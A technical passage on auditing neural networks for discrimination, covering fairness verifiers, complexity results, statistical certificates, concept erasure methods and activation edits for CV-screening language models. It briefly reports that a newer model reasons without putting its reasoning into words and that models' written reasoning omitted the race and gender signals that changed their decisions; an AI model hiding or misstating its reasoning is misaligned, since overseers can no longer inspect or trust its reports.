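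Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the alignment data. In the safety portion of Olmo-3's data, 4.6% of conversations mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This cause is plausible, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing it by changing the data and retraining the model.

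The surrounding text can also determine whether a bias appears. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements for six smaller models. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white, with effect sizes of 0.646 to 0.758 on a scale where 1 means the two sets of scores do not overlap. An intervention that changes no decisions under one advertisement may therefore change many under another, so the auditor needs test cases from the range of texts the employer uses.

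### How much of a network anyone can explain

A complete explanation of the network would make much of this searching unnecessary, but nobody can supply one for a large model. Anthropic has one of the main teams working on the problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although these are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

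These teams have unrestricted access to their own companies' models, so an outside auditor should not expect to do better. An auditor also cannot rely on the reasons a model writes out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This makes inspecting activations more urgent, even though full explanation now seems further off.

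An auditor can show that a network uses a protected attribute by finding one direction that, when altered at a realistic strength, changes decisions more than a matched control does. No search through probes and features can show that the network doesn't use the attribute, because the auditor would have to rule out every direction and every combination of directions.

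## Proving that a protected attribute cannot change a decision

An auditor can sometimes prove mathematically that changing the protected field never changes a network's decision, whatever the other fields contain. No search through the network's internals can establish this. The proof treats the network as one long formula, and it requires the weights, an input field that holds the attribute, and a fairly small network.

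### A claim about every pair of applicants

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a small hiring network to explain the problem. The network's inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's gender (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same score and experience. Individual fairness requires equal decisions within each pair but not across pairs, so a fair network can hire both people in one pair and reject both in another.

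Most tools for proving things about networks were built for another property, robustness. Robustness at a given input x, within a distance δ, is this condition:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same answer as x.

Local robustness requires a network to give the same decision for every input within a distance δ of one known input. For example, altering a few pixels should not make an image classifier mistake one digit for another. Individual fairness has no known input to start from, and the two applicants in a pair may be far apart in the protected attribute. Kim and colleagues point out that if δ were increased until the neighbourhood contained every applicant, the tool would have to prove that everybody gets the same decision, and a network that passed would be useless.

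A verifier instead runs two copies of the network side by side. Both receive the same score and experience, but one receives gender 0 and the other gender 1. The verifier then looks for a combination of score and experience for which the two copies give different decisions. If it can show that no such combination exists, it has proved the claim for every pair.

With 30 pairs, an auditor could try them all, but Kim and colleagues count more than 435 trillion possible applicants for one network trained on a German credit data set with 20 fields.

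### Bounding the output with intervals

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to cover all those applicants at once. The auditor gives each input a range instead of a value, works out the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, which uses the technique to repair unfair networks, illustrates it with this one:

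y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

The protected input x₁ lies between 0 and 8, the other input x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the network approves when y is zero or above. The sum x₁ + 6x₂ ranges from 0 − 6 = −6 to 8 + 6 = 14, as does the difference x₁ − 6x₂, so each unit lies between 0 and 14 after ReLU. The output therefore cannot fall below 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8.

The network can never produce −1.8, because both units would have to be 14 at once. The first unit reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. The calculation gives −1.8 because it ignores that both units use the same x₂. The true minimum is −0.6, for instance at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, where the units are 14 and 2.

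The loose bound does no harm here, because the network really is unfair. With x₂ at 0, an applicant with x₁ = 4 scores 0.2 and is approved, while one with x₁ = 8 scores −0.6 and is refused. Now suppose x₁ can only lie between 0 and 3. Each unit then lies between 0 and 9, and the computed lower bound is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network approves everyone and is trivially fair, but the bound does not rule out refusals.

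This method is sound because the computed output range always contains every output the network can produce. If the lower bound is zero or more, the network approves everyone in the input range. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the computed range may include refusals that the network never produces.

The remedy is to split the input range into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. For x₂ between 0 and 0.5, the units reach at most 6 and 3, so the output is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. For x₂ between 0.5 and 1, the first unit reaches at most 9 and the second is always 0, so the output is again at least 0.1. The negative half of the range gives the same two results with the units exchanged. Together, the four bounds prove that the output is at least 0.1 across the whole range, which a single bound could not prove.

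### Splitting the hiring example

The hiring network has two hidden units, followed by an output:

h₁ = ReLU(2 × score + 0.5 × gender + 1.2 × experience)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2 × score + 0.7 × gender + 0.4 × experience)

output = 0.2 × h₁ − h₂

A positive output means the applicant is hired. FairQuant, the tool that Kim and colleagues built, computes one output range for women and one for men. If both ranges lie above zero, or both below, every pair in the piece gets equal treatment. If one lies above and the other below, every pair gets unequal treatment. Otherwise, the piece is undecided. FairQuant also carries formulas in terms of the inputs through the layers, not just lower and upper bounds, which avoids some of the looseness in the previous example.

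Over all 60 applicants, the output range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both ranges cross zero, so FairQuant has to split one of the inputs. It estimates how much each input can move the output by multiplying the input's steepest effect by the width of its range. This gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it splits the interview score.

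For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. The network hires all of these applicants, so FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Scores of 1 to 3 remain undecided, so FairQuant splits them again and certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, another 20%.

The last 12 pairs are few enough to work out by hand:

| Years of experience | Score 1, woman | Score 1, man | Score 2, woman | Score 2, man |
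|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.48 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The network hires the woman and rejects the man in six of these pairs: the four with a score of 1 and up to three years of experience, and the two with a score of 2 and at least four years. It treats the man and woman equally in the other six. The network is fair to 24 of the 30 pairs, so no sound tool could certify more than 80%. The 60% that FairQuant certified after two splits is a lower bound on the true share, and further splitting can raise that bound but not lower it.

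The man with a score of 1 and no experience has an output of exactly zero, so under the rule the network refuses him. But in standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.2 comes out slightly less than 0.5, so the computed output is about 0.00000000000000006 and the network hires him. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* warns that a proof of this kind covers the network as mathematics and does not automatically cover rounding in the software that runs it. This rarely matters, but an auditor can guard against it by requiring the proof to show that outputs stay a small distance from the cut-off.

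### Solvers, reachable sets and searches

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) encodes the two copies of the network as exact constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver instead of using intervals. Each ReLU may be on or off, so each one can double the number of cases. Given 30 hours per network, the solver alone settled only one of 25.

The tool Fairify divides the inputs into as many as 16,000 pieces and simplifies the network for each piece. If a unit's total input never rises above zero within a piece, the unit always outputs zero there, so Fairify can delete it without changing any decision. When this is not enough, Fairify also deletes units that appear inactive based on 1,000 simulated applicants. A certificate obtained that way holds only for the reduced network, so an auditor should check that the owner will use that network.

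An auditor can also limit a Fairify query to part of the input space, such as people with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. Even in an unrestricted query, Biswas and Rajan take each field's range from the training data, so a certificate for working weeks of 1 to 100 hours does not cover someone who enters 0.

NNV3, a verification toolbox described by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, computes the set of outputs that the network can reach from a set of inputs. It describes a whole layer at once with a "star set":

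x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a central point, the v's are fixed directions, and the linear constraints Pα ≤ q limit how far the set extends in each direction. Every unit in the layer uses the same α's, so the set preserves information about which values can occur together. In the two-input example above, it would exclude the case where both units are 9.

Other tools mainly look for counterexamples. PyFair, from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, runs an invented applicant through the network and records which units are on and which are off. A solver then constructs an applicant who would switch one of those units, and PyFair repeats the process until two copies of the network give different decisions. If it exhausts every combination of on and off units without finding a difference, it has proved that the protected attribute cannot change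 the decision. HyFair, from *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, uses an optimiser to look for the pair of applicants whose scores differ most, then searches at random around that pair for worse cases.

Many of these tests use the same networks, which predict income from US census data, credit risk in Germany, or the response to a Portuguese bank's marketing. FairQuant's largest networks predict reoffending from the COMPAS data set. The PyFair row below gives results for PyCT, an older program that PyFair uses for its single-applicant search.

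| Tool | Networks | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify | 25, with 10 to 318 neurons | Limit of 30 minutes each | Counterexamples in 19, no verdict on 6, none certified as a whole |
| FairQuant | 32, with 9 to 10,000 hidden neurons | 0.01 seconds to 8 minutes | 19% to 99.8% of possible applicants certified; counterexamples in all 32 |
| NNV3 | 2, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons | 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per applicant | 89% and 87% of the applicants tested certified |
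| PyFair (PyCT) | 25, the same as Fairify's | 33 seconds to 10 hours where it succeeded | Counterexamples in 23 |
| HyFair | 20, with 10 to 318 neurons | 0.2 to 106 seconds to the first counterexample | More counterexamples than Fairify in 17 |

The percentages for FairQuant and NNV3 measure different things. NNV3's are shares of the people in a data set, each of whom gets a separate certificate. FairQuant's are shares of all possible combinations of answers on a form, with each combination counted equally. Real applicants are concentrated in a small part of that range, so a certified share of 95% could cover all of them or miss many. Kim and colleagues note that their method can weight the combinations by how common they are, and an auditor should ask for this.

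A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. FairQuant splits the input space into pieces, and when there are few inputs, the pieces soon become small enough to prove fair or unfair. For the COMPAS network with 10,000 neurons and six inputs, it took 101 seconds to certify 97.59% of the input space as fair and prove the other 2.4% unfair. For a census network with 128 neurons and 13 inputs, it took four minutes and left 80.87% of the space undecided.

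Allowing small differences in the permitted fields makes certification much harder. When Tumlin and colleagues let those fields vary by up to 0.1 as well, the certified share fell from 89% to 22% for the smaller network and from 87% to 27% for the larger. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because any useful network has a cut-off, and small differences can change the decision for applicants near it. The time per applicant also rose, to 5.5 seconds for the smaller network and 98.7 seconds for the larger.

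FairQuant found at least one counterexample in every network it examined, so an auditor should expect the strict claim to fail for most trained networks that receive the protected field. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes a similar point about a stricter property, that a private input must not affect the output at all. A network trained on data in which that input correlates with anything will violate this property, usually by a margin too small to matter. It is therefore more useful to ask how many people a violation affects and how badly.

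HyFair gives one measure of how badly a network discriminates. It holds an applicant's other fields fixed, tries different values of the protected attributes, and counts how many of 20 equal bands the scores fall into. For one census network, the most affected applicant's scores fell into 18.8 bands on average across runs, which means that applicant's score depended almost entirely on the protected attributes.

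### What a timeout means

A verifier that runs out of time has not shown whether a network is fair. On a credit network with 124 neurons, with age as the protected attribute, Fairify ran for 30 minutes without finding a counterexample or certifying anything. PyFair, which varied age and sex together, also timed out. FairQuant found nine counterexamples in the same network in 1.24 seconds, so an auditor who reported only that the first two tools had found no discrimination could have misled readers. FairQuant also certified 99.8% of the input space, but the remaining 0.2% would still contain more than 800 billion possible applicants.

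A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, observe that verifiers of large networks routinely need time limits, so they may stop without an answer. Their own method sorts inputs into those it proves cannot change a given decision, those it proves can, and those it leaves undecided. A fairness audit should report its results in the same three groups and state the time limit, because a case that is undecided after 100 seconds may be certified after an hour.

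A piece can remain undecided even without a timeout. FairQuant finished checking every network within its 30-minute limit, but it stops splitting a piece after 20 rounds, when the piece is about a millionth of the input space. From the fifteenth round, it also tests up to ten random applicants in each piece and stops splitting if one of them reveals a violation. The whole piece then counts as undecided, even if nearly everyone in it gets equal treatment. More rounds of splitting would reduce the undecided share.

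A certificate can conflict with other results, so an auditor should run a separate search for counterexamples before accepting one. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* treats two bank-marketing networks as certified by HyFair, but its own results list counterexamples that Fairify found in both. FairQuant found more than 5,000 in each of the networks with the same names. A difference in definitions could explain part of the conflict, because HyFair allows the two scores in a pair to differ by up to 0.05, and scores that close can still fall on either side of a cut-off. This doesn't explain the second network, where Fairify's worst counterexamples spread over about five score bands, each 0.05 wide. Running the disputed pair through the network would resolve such a conflict in a fraction of a second.

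### How hard the problem is in general

Better software will help, but there may be a limit to how much. Wurm calls this kind of fairness counterfactual fairness and proves that checking it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Chockler and Halpern found the same class of difficulty for their version of fairness. Because the problem is in co-NP, whenever the answer is "unfair", there is short evidence that anyone can check quickly, in this case one pair of applicants. Because the problem is also complete, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in co-NP.

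The proof turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and a solution is a choice of true and false values that meets all of them. Wurm builds a ReLU network g from any such puzzle, with outputs between 0 and 1. If the puzzle has a solution, g reaches 1 at that solution, and otherwise g is 0 for every input.

The combined network also takes a protected field t, which can be 0 or 1. It computes u = ReLU(g + t − 1) and approves when 2 − 2u is greater than 1. If the puzzle has no solution, u is always 0 and the network approves everyone. If the puzzle has a solution, then at an input where g is 1, changing t from 0 to 1 raises u from 0 to 1 and changes the decision from approval to refusal. The network is therefore fair exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast fairness checker could also quickly determine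 whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained on credit records may be far easier to check than one built from a puzzle. It also doesn't show that checking takes exponential time. Such claims usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Whether any method is fast (runs in polynomial time) on every case depends on whether P equals NP, which is still unknown.

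Proofs that cover a range of possible weights are harder still. They would be valuable in an audit because an ordinary proof covers one exact set of weights, and even rounding the weights to run the network on cheaper hardware produces a different set. Wurm considers whether any weights within given ranges can lead to a forbidden output. This problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which researchers generally believe is harder than any problem in NP. Narrow ranges do not make it easier. The problem is just as hard for networks without ReLUs, even though those networks are easy to check when the weights are fixed.

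The constraints stay linear when the weights are fixed, because the solver only multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers. If the weights are also unknown, it has to multiply unknowns by each other, which makes the constraints nonlinear. The proof relies on networks that use the same weight in two places, and Wurm leaves open the case where each weight appears only once.

Approximate methods can still give useful answers. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by 0.2%, roughly the error from rounding them to eight bits. Using NNV3, they proved that 69 of 100 test images would still be classified correctly, while the other 31 remained undecided. They tested robustness for single images, not fairness for all applicants.

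### Language models

None of these tools can handle language models, and size is only part of the reason. The largest COMPAS network has about nine million weights if its ten layers are equally wide, while the smallest language model in the previous section has two billion. De Palma and colleagues report useful proofs for image networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but these proofs concern changes around a single image.

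Language models also use attention, which combines information from different tokens by multiplying activations together. This makes the constraints nonlinear, even when the weights are fixed. Tumlin and colleagues state that NNV3 does not yet handle attention or models that generate text token by token.

A German credit form has about 10¹⁴ possible versions, whereas there are more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Most of these texts are nonsense, and nobody has an exact rule for excluding them. It is also unclear which texts would count as a pair differing only in gender. A form has a box for gender, but in a covering letter gender may appear in a name, a pronoun, a school or a hobby, and the auditor has to decide which of these to change.

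A statistical certificate is the practical alternative. The auditor defines a source of realistic applications, draws pairs from it at random that differ only in chosen details such as the name, and counts how often the decision changes. From the count, the auditor calculates an upper limit on the rate of changed decisions across the whole source. If none of n pairs changes, the limit at 95% confidence is:

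1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 1,000 pairs receives different decisions, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate of different decisions is below 0.3%. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, 22 of 1,500 pairs received different decisions, which would give a range of about 0.9% to 2.2% if those pairs were a random sample of a lender's applications. This calculation needs only black-box access, and the compute it requires depends on the number of pairs and the compute needed to run the model, not on the model's internal structure.

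Tumlin and colleagues use a related technique, conformal inference, for networks too large for exact proof. With 9,230 random samples, they can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same source will produce outputs inside a calculated set. Each check took about two minutes on an object detector. The set may leave out some outputs that the network can produce, so the result is not a proof for every input.

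Statistical certificates are weak on rare cases. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, repeated random sampling gave an estimated discrimination rate of 0% for four bank-marketing networks, but the concolic tester PyCT found a counterexample in each. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in a million, an auditor would need to test about three million pairs and find no changed decisions.

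The certificate also holds only for the source of applications that the auditor sampled. A certificate based on neutrally worded job advertisements, for example, would not cover an employer who uses the kind of wording that brought out bias in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's tests. If the model chooses its words partly at random, it may give different answers to the same application, so the auditor should compare the probabilities of approval, or run each application many times, before attributing a difference to the name.

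### What a proof about one field leaves out

All the proofs in this section concern a named input field. The postcode network from the first section would therefore receive a certificate covering every possible applicant, despite its unequal approval rates. A lender could get the same certificate for any network by deleting the field or setting its outgoing weights to zero.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* used this trick to make five test networks that were certain to be fair. Within 30 minutes, PyFair proved only the two smallest fair, which have 9 and 10 neurons, and it timed out on the three with 50 to 124. Inspecting the first layer would have proved all five fair in a minute, because a field whose weights there are all zero cannot affect the decision. An auditor should check for zero weights before starting a solver, and should not be impressed by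 a certificate that rests only on them.

An auditor can have the verifier vary a proxy field, such as postcode, instead of the protected attribute, but this rarely helps. The check will fail if the lender uses postcodes at all, whether or not the law allows that use.

A more promising approach is to start the proof partway through the network. The auditor treats the activations of one layer as the inputs, chooses a unit or direction that a probe has linked to the attribute, and has the verifier vary only that. In the first two-unit network from the previous section, the proof is immediate because s has zero weight. If the network instead decides using r − 2 + s, the verifier would return a counterexample such as r = 1.5, where changing s from 0 to 1 turns a refusal into an approval.

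Such a proof covers only the chosen unit or direction, and the attribute may also affect decisions through others. A counterexample may also be impossible in practice, because r and s come from the same application form and r = 1.5 may not occur with both values of s. Before reporting discrimination, the auditor has to find real or realistic applications that produce r = 1.5 with each value of s.

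## Removing the attribute and checking that it is gone

When an auditor finds that a network's decisions depend on a protected attribute, the developer can try to remove the attribute. Concept erasure rewrites the activations at one or more layers so that a probe can no longer predict the attribute from them. Fairness repair changes the weights so that the attribute no longer affects decisions. The auditor then has to check that the removal worked, which is hard because a representation can pass the usual check while still holding most of the information about the attribute.

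### From projection to LEACE

Concept erasure began with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction that separated male words from female ones and subtracted each word's component along it, an operation called projection. After one projection, a new probe could often still predict gender from other directions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) recounts that later researchers therefore repeated the projection, training a new probe each time, and then trained an eraser and a probe against each other.

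In 2023, Belrose and colleagues replaced this search with a formula called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). They proved that a representation x′ is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same in every group:

E[x′ | group A] = E[x′ | group B]

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so if each activation has the same average in both groups, the average score is also the same in both. No linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under any of the usual (convex) training losses.

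LEACE equalises the averages while changing the representations as little as possible, in average squared distance. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated, P keeps only the direction that separates the groups, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. With two groups and d for the difference between their means, this simplifies to:

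r(x) = x − t(x) d, where t(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

The number t(x) estimates how far an applicant leans towards group A. Its average is exactly 1 higher in group A than in group B, so subtracting t(x) times d makes the two group means equal.

Suppose a layer's first unit holds an applicant's experience score plus 1 for group A or minus 1 for group B, and its second unit holds the experience score alone. The groups are equally large, and experience averages 3 in both. An applicant with a score of 5 then has activations (6, 5) in group A and (4, 5) in group B. The group means differ only in the first unit, so plain projection sets that unit to 3 for everyone. This hides the group, but a later layer that reads experience from the first unit now gets the same value for every applicant. LEACE uses the second unit to calculate the group's contribution to the first and removes only that, which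 gives both applicants (5, 5).

### When a probe at chance proves nothing

An auditor who trains a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE will always find that it performs at chance. The formula makes the group means exactly equal on those data, so the best linear probe gives everyone the same score. This test can't show whether the attribute has been removed for other people. On new applicants, the group means will differ a little because LEACE estimated them from a sample. He et al. show that the remaining squared difference grows with the number of activations and shrinks with the number of people in the sample.

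One test of LEACE used four image models and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". It covered 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to erase. Probes were measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, but small neural network probes averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

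Neural-network probes can still recover the attribute after LEACE because LEACE equalises only the group averages. An earlier section described a unit that outputs −1 or +1 in group A and 0 in group B. LEACE would leave this unit unchanged because its group means are already equal, but a probe that squares its value identifies the group perfectly. The audited network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they can use the information that a nonlinear probe finds. Even at the last layer, which only computes a weighted sum, groups with equal average outputs can have unequal approval rates once the cut-off is applied.

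### Erasing nonlinear traces

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method, Obliviator, for removing these traces too. It uses a measure of dependence called HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), which is based on correlations between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the attribute. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a small network to rewrite the representations so that their HSIC with the attribute falls while their dependence on the original representations, and on the task labels if available, stays high. It then rearranges the result to make the task information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps.

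The main test used BERT, an older Google language model, and Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Before erasure, a probe could identify gender with 99.4% accuracy. The best earlier method left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on BERT's original representations, and 14 points above chance after BERT was fine-tuned for the occupation task. Two other tests used tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race. There, the best earlier methods left accuracy 9 to 13 points above chance. Obliviator reduced accuracy to about chance in all of these tests.

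Akbari and colleagues also show how a weak probe can mislead an auditor. In one experiment with a simpler eraser, the accuracy of neural-network probes fell to chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, reached about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine, which showed that they had earlier failed to learn information that was present. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the best of ten probes of two kinds. They also check whether a large probe can memorise the labels of its own training examples, which becomes difficult once the groups' representations overlap.

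Erasing an attribute this thoroughly can also remove information that the model needs for other tasks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared methods on BERT at the point where probes identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance. Obliviator's representations then predicted occupation with 61% accuracy if it had used occupation labels during erasure and 56% if it had not. The paper's own method kept 74% without those labels. It trains one network to write a representation independent of gender and another to rebuild the original from that representation plus the person's gender. If the first network discards anything besides gender, the reconstruction gets worse. Removing gender to this degree therefore did not require the additional 13 to 18 points of accuracy that Obliviator lost.

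Some loss is unavoidable, however. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper limit on the information that a perfectly erased representation x′ can share with the original x:

I(x′; x) ≤ H(x | group)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the group is known. For a layer with only the unit s from an earlier section, which is 1 for 90% of group A and 10% of group B, the limit is about 0.47 bits out of 1. No rewriting of a single two-valued unit can reach this limit, because it either leaves some information about the group or removes all the information the unit carried.

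The loss of task accuracy also depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with the task label. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation in the tweets, which the model had to classify as happy or sad. When half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African-American English, reducing the accuracy of predicting race to 55% lowered task accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, the same erasure lowered task accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. The gap between the groups in the share of tweets classified as happy fell from 37.5 percentage points to 6.7.

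A developer can also remove fewer directions from the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions approximately match, and they let the user choose how many directions to keep. An approximate match does not guarantee equal means, so they also offer a version that applies LEACE first.

### When the attribute and the task go together

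Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and a linear score averages 1 among people who would repay and 0 among people who would not, in both groups. The average score is then 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the representation behind the score is not linearly guarded, even though the two groups have the same average score among people with the same outcome.

An eraser could equalise the groups' average scores by adding 0.3 to the score of everyone in group B. People who would repay then average 1 in group A and 1.3 in group B, and people who would not repay average 0 in group A and 0.3 in group B. This removes the overall gap, but a linear probe given the outcome can now distinguish the groups.

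He and colleagues prove that every linear score faces this conflict. Write π for the share of a group who would repay, m for the average score of its members who would not, and d now for how much higher its repayers score on average. Equal group averages require:

m_A − m_B = π_B d_B − π_A d_A

With both d's equal to 1, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which is the shift in the example. When the attribute and the task are associated, a representation cannot be linearly guarded both across the whole population and among people with the same outcome, unless it loses its linear signal about the outcome. A stronger eraser does not remove this conflict, because a representation that is fully independent of the group and still contains information about repayment must also contain some information about the group among people with the same outcome.

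The auditor therefore needs to know how much the outcome alone reveals. With β for the difference between the two repayment rates, the highest AUC that anyone can reach from the outcome alone is:

AUC = 1/2 + |β|/2

Here β is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the ceiling is 0.65. We can check this by picking one person at random from each group. The probability that the member of group A would repay and the member of group B would not is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The probability that they have the same outcome is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. Adding half of that, 0.23, to 0.42 gives 0.65.

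A probe score above 0.65 shows that the representation contains information beyond repayment. A lower score may only mean that the probe is poor, so the auditor also has to test people who would repay separately from people who would not.

### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tried this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the ceiling was 0.886.

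They compared LEACE with a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means separately among images with a collapsed lung and images without. The table gives AUCs on new patients for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| What the probe predicts | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all images together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
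| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a probe given the diagnosis could still identify which patients had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771. An auditor would have approved the result after checking only that a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and that the best probe on new data scored below the ceiling. The linear diagnosis also became much worse, especially for collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated.

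TC-LEACE left about as much information about the attribute within each diagnosis as the method it was compared with, and avoided 76% of the loss in the linear diagnosis. On the face data, its advantage appeared mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, and it was not statistically significant over all 85 pairs. Nonlinear probes could still recover the attribute after either method.

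A third method, which other researchers had proposed for protecting sensitive attributes in medical images, subtracts the overall difference between group means from the images' representations. In this test it made the attribute easier to detect, raising the AUC of neural-network probes within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

The choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE resembles the choice between fairness measures. LEACE makes group averages equal across everyone, which corresponds to a parity gap of zero, while TC-LEACE makes them equal among people with the same outcome, which corresponds to error-rate gaps of zero. The auditor should decide which of these the law or the audit requires before checking whether the attribute is gone.

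### Editing race and gender in hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed race and gender from language models that screen CVs. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in simple tests with four different instructions, then added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

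With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even with the instructions against bias still in place. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly after reading Meta's description. Asking for written reasoning first removed these gaps, but adding the 10% limit brought gaps back. Deleting every phrase about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

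The written reasoning contained no mention of race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

The sensitivity to harmless rewording that Yang and colleagues measured probably does not explain these results, because random changes would favour each group about equally often. Later, Wang and colleagues also found gaps in the same directions.

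The edit works on the activations while the model runs, and leaves the weights alone:

1. Run invented scenarios through the model in versions for each group, and average the activations at each layer for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each entry by that unit's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
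4. For every token and every layer, replace the activations v with v − (v·u − b)u, once for race and once for gender.

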